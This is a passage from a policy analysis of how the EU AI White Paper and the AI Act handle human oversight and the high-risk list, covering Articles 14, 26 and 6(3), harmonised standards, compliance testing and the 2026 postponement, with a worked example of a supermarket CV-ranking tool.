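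Belfield and colleagues thought it clearly insufficient. The component may be exactly what needs testing, and they expected AI systems to become more general and to be built into larger systems more often. Google's comparison is also weaker than it first seems, because builders need to know how much weight the bricks can bear, even though the brickmaker doesn't need to know about the building. Similarly, a benefits agency can train its handlers, but it may depend on the supplier to show them how certain the software is about each answer.

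Part of the problem disappears if the list applies when someone puts a system to a particular use. An agency that adopts a general-purpose system to assess eligibility has chosen a high-risk use, whatever else the system can do. But this works only if someone makes that choice knowingly. A claims handler may paste a claim into a chatbot and ask whether to refuse it, without the agency's approval. The use is on the list, but the manager responsible for oversight doesn't know about it.

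### When performance changes

The case for a human reviewer often depends on how well the system and the reviewer perform, and both change. Suppose a claims handler processes 40 claims a day and the software gets one in 20 wrong. The handler will see about two errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If an update reduces the error rate to one in 2,000, the handler will see about one error every 50 working days. Belfield and colleagues worried that better average performance would leave operators unprepared for the unusual errors that remain.

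Systems can also get worse. Software trained on last year's claims may make mistakes on this year's if parliament changes the benefit rules. A list won't reflect this unless someone monitors the system and reports back.

Whether a use needs a human also depends on the available alternative. Google argued that AI should be judged against the existing process, and that lower accuracy may be acceptable where people need an urgent answer and there aren't enough qualified staff, as in medical triage during a crisis. Requiring a specialist to approve each result could then be right in a city with plenty of specialists but harmful in a region with none. Google's argument is reasonable for emergencies, but an organisation could also cut staff and then cite the shortage as a reason to drop the review.

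An AI system's performance matters much less when a human is needed for reasons other than accuracy. Google wanted humans to decide criminal guilt even if AI could reduce bias, so a better system would not remove that use from its list. Uses that need a human because of dignity or accountability are therefore easier to list in advance than those that need one because of error rates.

### Rules, standards and who pays for deciding

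In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Courts and authorities decide much of what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at "excessive" speed. The White Paper combined the two: its list of sectors was close to a rule about who must comply, and its call for "appropriate" human involvement was a standard for what they must do.

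Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make sense when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a detailed rule on credit decisions costs €2 million to write, while under a standard each lender spends €10,000 on advice about what "appropriate" means. With 5,000 lenders, the advice costs €50 million, while the rule costs €7 million in total even if each lender spends €1,000 reading it. If only 20 organisations in Europe have a particular use, the advice costs €200,000 and the rule isn't worth writing. A list therefore suits common, similar decisions, such as those on consumer credit and benefits, better than unusual systems.

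The choice between a rule and a standard also determines who has to work out which uses need a human. Under a rule, legislators and their officials do most of this work. Under a standard, each provider and deployer has to reach its own answer, and regulators and courts check some of those answers later. A large bank can afford this more easily than a company with ten employees. The applicant may also lose the house to another buyer before anyone establishes that a person should have reviewed the case.

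Rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive, meaning that they cover some cases where applying them doesn't serve their purpose and miss others where it would. A requirement for human approval is over-inclusive if it applies to exact copies of a banned video, and a sector list without education is under-inclusive because it misses an exam-fraud detector. Kaplow pointed out that this results from a rule being simple, and that a more complex rule can fit better. The eight entries for consumer credit would fit better than one, but someone has to write them, and lenders have to learn them.

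Much of the criticism in 2020 was that the rule was too simple. The digital rights organisation CDT warned in its *Supporting Document for EU Commission Open Consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) that dividing AI into high and low risk could be too rigid for uses that depend heavily on context. The IIEA added that medium-risk uses would get either too much regulation or no new regulation. Belfield and colleagues, and Schaake and colleagues, wanted more than two levels of risk. That would make each misclassification less serious, but it would also create more boundaries to argue over, since five levels, for example, have four boundaries instead of one.

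The EDPS criticised the White Paper's approach as "all or nothing" and recommended some safeguards for every AI application, with more as the risk rises, as in EU data protection law. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), an advocacy group, also opposed regulating only high-risk uses and wanted a law with a larger scope. Basic duties for every system would make omissions from the list less damaging, since a missed system would still have some documentation and a route for complaints. But they would require paperwork for many harmless systems, and they wouldn't determine which decisions need a person.

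More careful drafting can't remove the problem altogether. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture": they apply clearly to familiar cases and uncertainly to others. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it might or might not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't settle everything beforehand because they don't know all the facts that will arise and haven't decided what they would want in situations they never imagined.

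"AI used for recruitment" has the same open texture. It clearly covers software that ranks applicants, and almost certainly doesn't cover a calendar that offers them interview times. Software that selects who sees the job advertisement is harder to classify, because it never rejects anyone but can stop people from applying. Standards have unclear boundaries too. The German think tank cep complained that the White Paper's definition of high-risk gave too little legal certainty because it didn't clarify when risks were "significant".

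To cover unforeseen cases, the Commission proposed a clause for exceptional instances and periodic reviews of the list. Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep both. DIGITALEUROPE feared that open-ended exceptions would create uncertainty, and asked for evidence, consultation and a transition period before any change to the list. These conditions seem reasonable for most changes, but if a new use were already injuring people, a long transition would protect firms while the injuries continued.

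### What a list does well

The most obvious advantage of a list is legal certainty. A small company deciding whether to build recruitment software can look up whether the duties apply, instead of paying a lawyer to guess how a regulator will weigh four factors. Industry valued this certainty, but not consistently. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a closed set of exceptions to provide it, but also wanted developers and deployers to assess risks themselves because AI has "infinite scenarios". Both positions would limit what the law could demand of DIGITALEUROPE's members.

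A list also helps to treat people equally. If two towns use the same software to refuse housing support, one may decide that "appropriate" oversight means a caseworker for every refusal, and the other that it means a complaints form. If the list required a human decision for such refusals, applicants in both towns would get a caseworker. One town might still give caseworkers 20 minutes for each file and the other two minutes, so the list would equalise the procedure more than the quality of the review.

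A list also makes enforcement easier. An inspector can check whether a use is on the list and whether each refusal was signed before it was sent. Deciding whether the oversight was "appropriate" takes longer, and better-paid lawyers can dispute the decision. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations commonly worried that authorities would lack the resources for enforcement. Checking signatures would take few resources, though a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the file.

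The remaining advantage is that firms with a stake in the outcome don't decide whether the law applies to them. Belfield and colleagues opposed letting developers and deployers classify their own products case by case or assess for themselves whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. They argued that developers often aren't experts in the risks their systems could cause, and that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework". They cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as examples of self-assessment failing.

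Google and DIGITALEUROPE preferred self-assessment, with regulators able to investigate later. Their best argument is that the deployer knows the context and an outside assessor may not. But a firm can give an outside assessor the facts without assessing its own system. In the consultation, 62% of respondents supported combining checks before and after a system reaches the market. For the checks beforehand, 28% specifically chose external assessment of high-risk applications and 21% chose self-assessment, so neither had broad support by itself.

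Instead of a high-risk list, Access Now proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every application in every sector. Anyone who wanted to develop or deploy an application would have to show that it does not violate human rights. Public registers would contain the results, so outsiders could challenge a weak assessment. This would avoid the gaps in a list, but even a system that recommends films would need an assessment, and someone would need the time to read them all.

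There is also a democratic argument for having legislators write the list. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted open debate and a democratic process to set the criteria for risk. Google similarly conceded in 2019 that leaving the standards for the most contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic. A parliament can decide whether a machine should ever find someone guilty of a crime, even though it is poorly placed to predict the error rate of next year's credit software.

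## What does the AI Act fix about human oversight, and what does it leave open?

The AI Act keeps the White Paper's mix of a rule and a standard. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, so a company can usually look up whether the duties bind it. Deciding what oversight those duties require is mostly a matter of judgement, apart from one precise rule on biometric identification. Article 14 sets out what providers must make possible, and Article 26 sets out what deployers must do.

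### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 has five paragraphs, reproduced in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. A provider can therefore break the law by selling a system that nobody could oversee, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Act doesn't define "effectively", which causes many of the later difficulties.

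Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour (*Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). If a shop manager might use recruitment software to choose whom to make redundant, the software's provider has to consider that too.

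This aim is narrower than the usual reasons for wanting a human involved. Fundamental rights include dignity, but Article 14 does not entitle the person affected to speak to the overseer.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The White Paper named only the intended use and its possible effects, so autonomy is a useful addition. Software that ranks job applications and software that also emails the rejections have much the same purpose, but the second leaves people less time to notice a mistake. However, the Act doesn't specify how much oversight a given level of risk or autonomy requires.

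The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as an override button, where that is technically feasible. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking 50 applications a week. Providers have some incentive to prefer giving instructions, because instructions cost little to write and the deployer pays for following them.

Paragraph 4 contains most of the substance. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

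- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

The abilities listed in Article 14(4) are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that some of them matter little for its product. The provider also only has to enable oversight, whether or not anyone exercises it. If a recruiter can override every ranking but never has, the tool may be excellent or the recruiter may not be checking it, and the provider would have complied either way. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, because people can read an on-screen warning about a bias and still have it.

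Paragraph 5 is much more specific. When a remote biometric identification system reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks makes a large difference. Suppose a search of a stadium crowd wrongly flags 50 people, and a typical reviewer would confirm one false match in ten. A single reviewer would confirm five. Two reviewers who judged independently would both confirm about one false match in a hundred, or roughly one person in every two such searches. If the second reviewer simply agreed with the first, the number would stay at five.

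The rule is less demanding than it sounds, because Recital 73 in the Act's preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, automatic log entries may also be enough to document their checks.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are probably among the main users of biometric identification systems, so a country could exempt many of the searches the rule was written for. Separate provisions would still forbid the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but would not necessarily require a second reviewer.

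### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority.

The White Paper did not assign responsibility for each part of oversight. The Act does, and its division is sensible because a software company can't know whether a customer's staff are competent. The requirement that overseers have authority is probably the most valuable part, since a junior recruiter who needs a regional manager's permission to move one candidate up the list will soon stop asking. The required "support" could be read to include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't specify how much time, and it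 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

In the July 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but weakened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, without having to guarantee any individual's level. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the reason was that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms in particular. The change shouldn't affect overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to be competent. It does affect their colleagues, who may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

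The amendment may reduce the oversight duty itself for some product-linked systems. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other EU product laws already give equivalent protection. It can then limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, provided this does not lower the overall level of protection.

### What happened to the White Paper's four forms

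The AI Act preserves *live monitoring with a stop* more fully than the White Paper's other forms of oversight. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interrupt it, and the final text adds that the system must halt in a safe state. At least in principle, this addresses the objection that stopping a system can itself be dangerous.

The White Paper treated *built-in limits* as a form of oversight in their own right. Under the Act, people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and what the provider builds in must help them do so. Recital 73 still mentions operational constraints that the system cannot override, but a provider that offered only such constraints would struggle to satisfy Article 14(1).

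*Review after effect* became optional. Providers must make it possible to reverse an output, but neither article obliges a deployer to review a decision when someone objects. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This may help them write a better complaint, but to get a new decision they have to rely on data protection law or sector rules.

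*Review before effect* also became optional, except for biometric matches. The White Paper gave benefit refusals as an example of decisions that a human might review first, but the Act does not require this. Articles 14 and 26 alone would allow a benefits agency to let software refuse claims by itself, provided that competent staff can monitor it, reverse its refusals and stop it.

The AI Act almost never requires a person to approve each decision. Even the biometric rule covers only matches that a deployer wants to act on. This is a reasonable default for a law that covers both power grids and job applications, because mandatory approval easily turns into routine signing. But someone refused benefits then depends on how the agency chooses to oversee the system, or on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

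### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already had the five-paragraph structure. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made some of the duties easier to meet. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. This change was necessary because not even the developers of a large neural network fully understand it. The proposal also required anomalies to be dealt with as soon as possible, but the final text drops that time limit. It adds a requirement that oversight measures be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, which can justify more oversight for a dangerous system or less for a low-risk one.

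Other changes made the duties stricter. The proposal required two people to confirm a biometric match, but it did not require them to do so separately or to be competent, trained and authorised. The final Act added those conditions along with the exception for police, border and asylum authorities, so the rule is better designed but may apply to fewer searches.

The largest change affected deployers, which the proposal called "users". The proposal obliged them to follow the provider's instructions but set no explicit requirements for whom they chose as overseers. A company could have assigned oversight to an untrained temporary worker without clearly breaking the law. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

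### A CV-ranking tool under the Act

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys software that gives each applicant a score, and a recruiter opens the 300 highest-ranked CVs. Annex III covers tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the software is high-risk. The table shows how the main duties would apply.

| Matter | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
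|---|---|---|
| The screen | The recruiter must be able to interpret and override the ranking | Whether to show a score, the reasons for it or the whole CV |
| The instructions | The provider must describe the oversight measures | How many CVs to check, and which ones |
| The overseer | Someone with competence, training, authority and support | Hours of training, number of recruiters, minutes for each CV |
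| Automation bias | The recruiter must be able to stay aware of it | Whether a warning is enough |
| Stopping | The recruiter must be able to interrupt the tool, where appropriate | How bad the results must be before anyone does |
| Records | The chain must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | How often anyone reads them |
| Applicants | The chain must tell them that it is using the system | How much detail to give about the ranking |
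| Low-ranked CVs | No general duty to open them | Whether a person checks all, some or none |

The last row matters most to applicants. Nobody opens 2,700 of the CVs, so a low rank works as a rejection for those applicants. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 135 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work, and would defeat much of the purpose of buying the tool. Checking a random 5% would take less than seven hours. If the software had wrongly given low scores to 54 good candidates (2% of the unopened CVs), the recruiter would find about three of them. That might reveal a problem with the software, but the other 51 would still be rejected unless the chain investigated further.

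A provider could recommend any of these arrangements and argue that it was commensurate with the risk. The chain could do more than the provider recommends. If it does no checks, it may face more legal risk under Article 22 of the GDPR than under the AI Act, because an unchecked ranking comes close to a fully automated rejection.

### Who writes the missing detail

Technical standards are supposed to fill many of these gaps. When the Commission accepts a harmonised standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. They can comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements. A standard would give the CV tool's provider something closer to a rule, without legislators having to write one for every use.

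In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards for the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and experts from companies, universities and other organisations do much of the drafting. According to DIN's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the fourth working group of JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for human oversight.

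The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026, where "pr" marks a draft. It can be confused with an earlier draft, prEN 18229-1, which covered oversight together with logging and transparency, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. DIN published the new draft on 7 August 2026, and the German public could comment until 7 October. The drafters still have to address the comments, the national bodies have to approve a final version, and the Commission has to publish the standard's reference before anyone benefits from the presumption of conformity.

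The table of contents from DIN gives a good idea of the draft's scope. It has three categories of oversight measure:

- *Retrospective review* resembles the White Paper's review after effect.
- *Continuous monitoring* resembles live monitoring.
- *Alert-triggered intervention* has no direct counterpart among the four forms. It could suit the CV tool, for example by calling a recruiter when an application is in an unfamiliar format, but it would miss mistakes that don't set off an alert.

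No category is named for approving outputs before they take effect. The drafters provide for something similar in a separate part on remote biometric identification, which includes technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

Other headings cover problems that the White Paper left out, such as how quickly someone must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and how to deal with overloaded overseers. Another covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness of it that the Act requires. But the part on automation bias takes up less than a page, while the one on biometrics takes up over three.

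The standard will probably leave many of the supermarket's questions open. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary describes it as sector-neutral and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard that covers scanners, CV tools and border control is unlikely to set how many minutes a recruiter should spend on each application. It can, however, require the provider to choose a measure and document the reasons, which an inspector can then check.

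### Who can see the standards being written

If standards decide much of what "effective" oversight means in practice, it matters who drafts them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that outsiders could not see minutes or a list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bound all participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting, and that participants must respect a code of conduct, which the organisers remind them of at the start of each meeting. That is a weak answer, because outsiders can't learn from a code of conduct who attended or what they argued for.

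The group took its complaint to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry. In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked to meet Commission staff to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations, and how it would handle requests for documents. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, but her request puts it under pressure while the standards are still unfinished.

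DIN sells the draft from €105.20, which is trivial for a software company but could put off a rejected applicant or a small charity. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose certain harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. That reasoning should help people who want to read the finished AI standards, but it is less clear that it helps them see a draft in time to influence it.

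Involving companies in the drafting makes sense because they know what their products can do, and some confidentiality may make experts more willing to admit problems. Neither reason justifies hiding who took part, especially when the companies that have to follow a standard may have helped write it.

### Checklists and experiments

Someone must also check whether oversight works. In a position paper, Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments, but they have not tried out either method.

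An auditor using a checklist would record whether the overseers have learned about automation bias, have received adequate training and have a stop button. Auditing the CV tool this way would be quick and cheap, and it would expose a company that had done nothing. But it can only show that some of the conditions for good oversight exist. A recruiter may have attended the training and still be unable to recognise a bad ranking. Langer and colleagues add that the checklist could grow endlessly, to include items such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of their shifts, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the audit.

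In an experiment, people would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected them accurately. The researchers could also compare designs, for example by showing some recruiters only a score and others an explanation of it.

Suppose researchers hid 50 wrong rankings among 1,000 applications and the recruiters caught 30. The best estimate of the recruiters' catch rate would be 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. Halving that range would take about 200 planted errors. The researchers would also need to count the correct rankings that the recruiters made worse. Even then, Article 14 does not specify whether catching 60% of errors counts as effective oversight.

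Experiments need people trained in psychology or in studying how users interact with computers, and small providers rarely employ them. A result from supermarket recruiters may not hold for hospital recruiters, or for the same recruiters after a software update. Langer and colleagues therefore think oversight requirements may have to draw on analyses that combine many studies. This would spread the work, though the combined result might not fit any particular workplace well.

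People also disagree about what counts as an error in some cases. Researchers can plant a foreign degree that the software has misread, because everyone can agree on what the degree is. It is harder to agree on whether a ranking is fair, since there are several definitions of fairness and a ranking can't satisfy all of them at once. So an experiment may measure how well recruiters catch clerical mistakes but not how well they catch discrimination, which worried legislators more.

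Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment if a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. This is sensible but may not lead to many experiments, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. For example, a company could tick every box even though nobody there reads the files. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on how many people the system affects and how badly it could harm them. A tool that ranks a million applicants a year could justify an experiment even if its paperwork were perfect.

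Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. The lack of standards is worse for careful companies than for careless ones, since a small firm that takes the law seriously might give up on a useful tool because it can't tell what would be enough.

For now, the provider of the CV tool would judge its own compliance before selling it. According to Recital 43 of the amended Act (EUR-Lex text), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by an outside body. National authorities can investigate later, but they too would need some way to distinguish good oversight from oversight that is only well documented.

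### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties in Annex III areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The regulation that postponed them appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The CV tool and other Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

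According to recital 40 of the amending regulation, Parliament and the Council postponed the date because standards, other technical specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law. They concluded that keeping the original date could raise the cost of compliance significantly. This is plausible for oversight in particular, because the draft on human oversight had only just gone out for comment in August 2026. Each provider would have had to decide alone what "effective" meant and might have had to redesign its product a year later.

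The delay also leaves the people the law is meant to protect with fewer safeguards. Companies can use CV tools for another 16 months without meeting the Act's oversight duties, although data protection and equality law still apply. Parliament and the Council could have started with the duties that need no technical standard, such as choosing a competent overseer with the authority to overrule the system.

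In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, with a latest possible date. A&O Shearman reports that the final text sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates make planning easier and give companies no reason to delay the drafting of standards to gain time, but the duties may take effect before the standards are ready. The Commission must try to have the necessary support ready in time, but its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

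Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, Recital 39 allows it to sell more units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new customers in 2030 without ever having had to comply with Article 14. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for a supermarket's recruitment software. Software usually changes often, which should limit the exemption, but providers will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

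## How does the AI Act's list of high-risk uses cope with change?

In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council dropped the White Paper's test of which sector a system is used in. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can instead be classed as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III.

### Regulated products

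Under the product route, a high-risk AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans will usually qualify, because EU medical device law requires this assessment for most diagnostic software.

This route needs little updating, since a change in medical device law also changes which AI systems count as high-risk. But Annex I has two sections, and most of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft. Article 14 itself will therefore not bind the maker of the White Paper's driverless car. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union expects matching requirements to be added to the laws on those products "in due course".

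### The eight areas of Annex III

*Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists 25 uses in eight areas. The table gives one use from each area and compares the areas with the White Paper's examples.

| Area | One listed use | In the White Paper's examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely against a database | Yes, as an exception |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply | Energy and transport |
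| Education | Evaluating what students have learned | No |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Yes, as an exception |
| Essential services | Assessing who is eligible for public benefits | Social security, but not banking |
| Law enforcement | Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime | No |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Yes |
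| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and apply the law | The judiciary, but not elections |

The new areas fill gaps that critics pointed out in 2020. AlgorithmWatch named VioGén, a system for forecasting gender-based violence, which would now fall under the law enforcement area. The education area includes software that detects forbidden behaviour during tests, although a provider could argue that an essay written at home isn't a test. The entries cover specific uses within each area, so software that sorts a police force's email isn't on the list.

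A named use can still cover more than legislators probably had in mind. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance lists software that searches a media archive for selected people, such as public figures, as an example of high-risk identification. The White Paper's definition required continuous identification in a public space, so it would not have covered an archive search. Under the Act, a broadcaster labelling old footage of a minister would apparently need two people to confirm each match separately.

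### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software in a listed area does little more than tidy documents, and Article 6(3) lets it out of the high-risk class. The general idea is that a system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on this if the system meets any one of four conditions. Recital 53, in the text of the Act from the Council of the European Union, illustrates them:

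- *A narrow procedural task*, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications.
- *Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete*, such as polishing the language of a document someone has drafted.
- *Detecting patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them*, such as checking afterwards whether a teacher has departed from his or her usual grading. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
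- *A task that prepares for an assessment*, such as translating or indexing the documents.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot use the exemption. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Most of Annex III concerns judgements about people, so the exemption mainly covers software that handles files.

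Suppose the supermarket chain is choosing between two recruitment tools. Tool A copies each applicant's qualifications and dates of employment from the CV into a standard form. Tool B fills in the same form and adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well the applicant suits the job.

Both tools analyse job applications, so both fall under a listed high-risk use. Tool A performs a narrow procedural task and evaluates nobody, so it does no profiling and is exempt from the high-risk class. Tool B predicts how well someone will do a job, which is profiling, and that alone keeps it in the high-risk class. Even without profiling, it would probably have met none of the four conditions for exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines don't allow a system to count as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation.

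A small new feature could bring Tool A back into the high-risk category. If it could hide every applicant without a driving licence, it would be filtering applications, and someone could miss out on the job because the tool misread one line of their CV. It is debatable whether checking for a licence "evaluates" a person, but the software would certainly influence the outcome. The teacher example in Recital 53 raises a similar problem, because software that compares a named teacher's marks with their past marks comes close to evaluating performance at work, which is one of the GDPR's examples of profiling.

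Software that checks marks after the teacher has given them may be exempt, while software that proposes marks for the teacher to confirm is not, even if the teacher reads every paper in both cases. This distinction is sensible given automation bias, because a teacher who marks first forms a view before the software can influence it.

The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council dropped the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is available from the registration. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the system meets that condition. The change saves the provider perhaps an hour of writing but makes a doubtful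 exemption much harder for a journalist or a rejected applicant to spot.

### How the list can change

Article 7 allows the Commission to add, modify or remove high-risk uses by delegated act. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use must both belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of uses already on the list. Technological novelty or public concern alone isn't enough to add a use.

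The text of Article 7 on artificialintelligenceact.eu has eleven criteria for judging that risk. They include:

- how widely people use the system, or are likely to;
- what data it processes;
- what harm it has already done, and how many people it could harm;
- whether those affected depend on the outcome or are in a weak position;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- how large the benefits are, and how well existing law already protects people.

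The Commission must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. It weighs this criterion for a use as a whole, alongside ten others, so a provider can't take its own product off the list by adding a reviewer. This limits the circularity of letting human review take a use off the list.

To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. This burden is reasonable, because removing a use too early takes safeguards away from the people affected, while keeping it on the list too long costs companies money. The Commission can also change the four exemption conditions. It may add or loosen a condition only if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that this is necessary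 to maintain protection.

Parliament or the Council can block any of these changes within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years unless either objects. Changing the list this way is much quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission can do it only within the eight areas.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to check the list of uses every year, but to review the eight areas themselves only by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. If a harmful use outside those areas appeared in September 2028, the next scheduled review of the areas would be in 2032. The Commission could propose a change to the law sooner, and in an obvious emergency it presumably would.

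Self-help and emotional support chatbots may already pose this problem. According to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, the Commission wants more evidence on these chatbots and will monitor them in later reviews. If the evidence showed that they were harmful, they might not clearly fit any of the listed areas. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager doesn't decide whether the teenager gets a school place, a job or a benefit. If it recognised emotions from the teenager's voice, it could come under biometrics, but one that only exchanged text probably could not. If no area covered these chatbots, the Commission would need Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

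That need not take years. The Commission's first review also found a gap in the Act's separate list of banned practices, which did not cover AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added a ban to the July 2026 amendment, less than eight months after the Commission proposed amending the Act. This ban was unusually easy to pass, though, because a bill was already in progress and hardly anyone would defend the practice. Emotional support chatbots have many satisfied users, so a law on them would be more contentious.

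### What has changed since 2024

So far the Commission has not added or removed any uses. The July 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Annex III, the exemption in Article 6(3), Article 7 or Article 112.

The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, although the reviews are meant to be yearly. The review drew on meetings with national governments in May and June 2025, a consultation, and databases of AI incidents. Many governments saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that it was too early, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on classification.

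The fact that the list hasn't changed is therefore weak evidence that it is a good one. No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so there has been little chance to find out which harmful systems escape them. The wording of the entries is better evidence. "Evaluate candidates" specifies the software's purpose but not how it works, so it covers a program that counted keywords in 2020 as well as a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant in 2026. Entries tied to a recognisable decision, such as granting asylum or refusing a benefit, should remain relevant for as long as people make those decisions.

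The scope of the entry on critical infrastructure has changed, however, without any change to its text. The entry covers "safety components", a term Parliament and the Council redefined in July because they feared the old definition would make too many systems high-risk. Software no longer counts if its only role is to assist users, save money, improve performance or control quality in ways unrelated to safety. It still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

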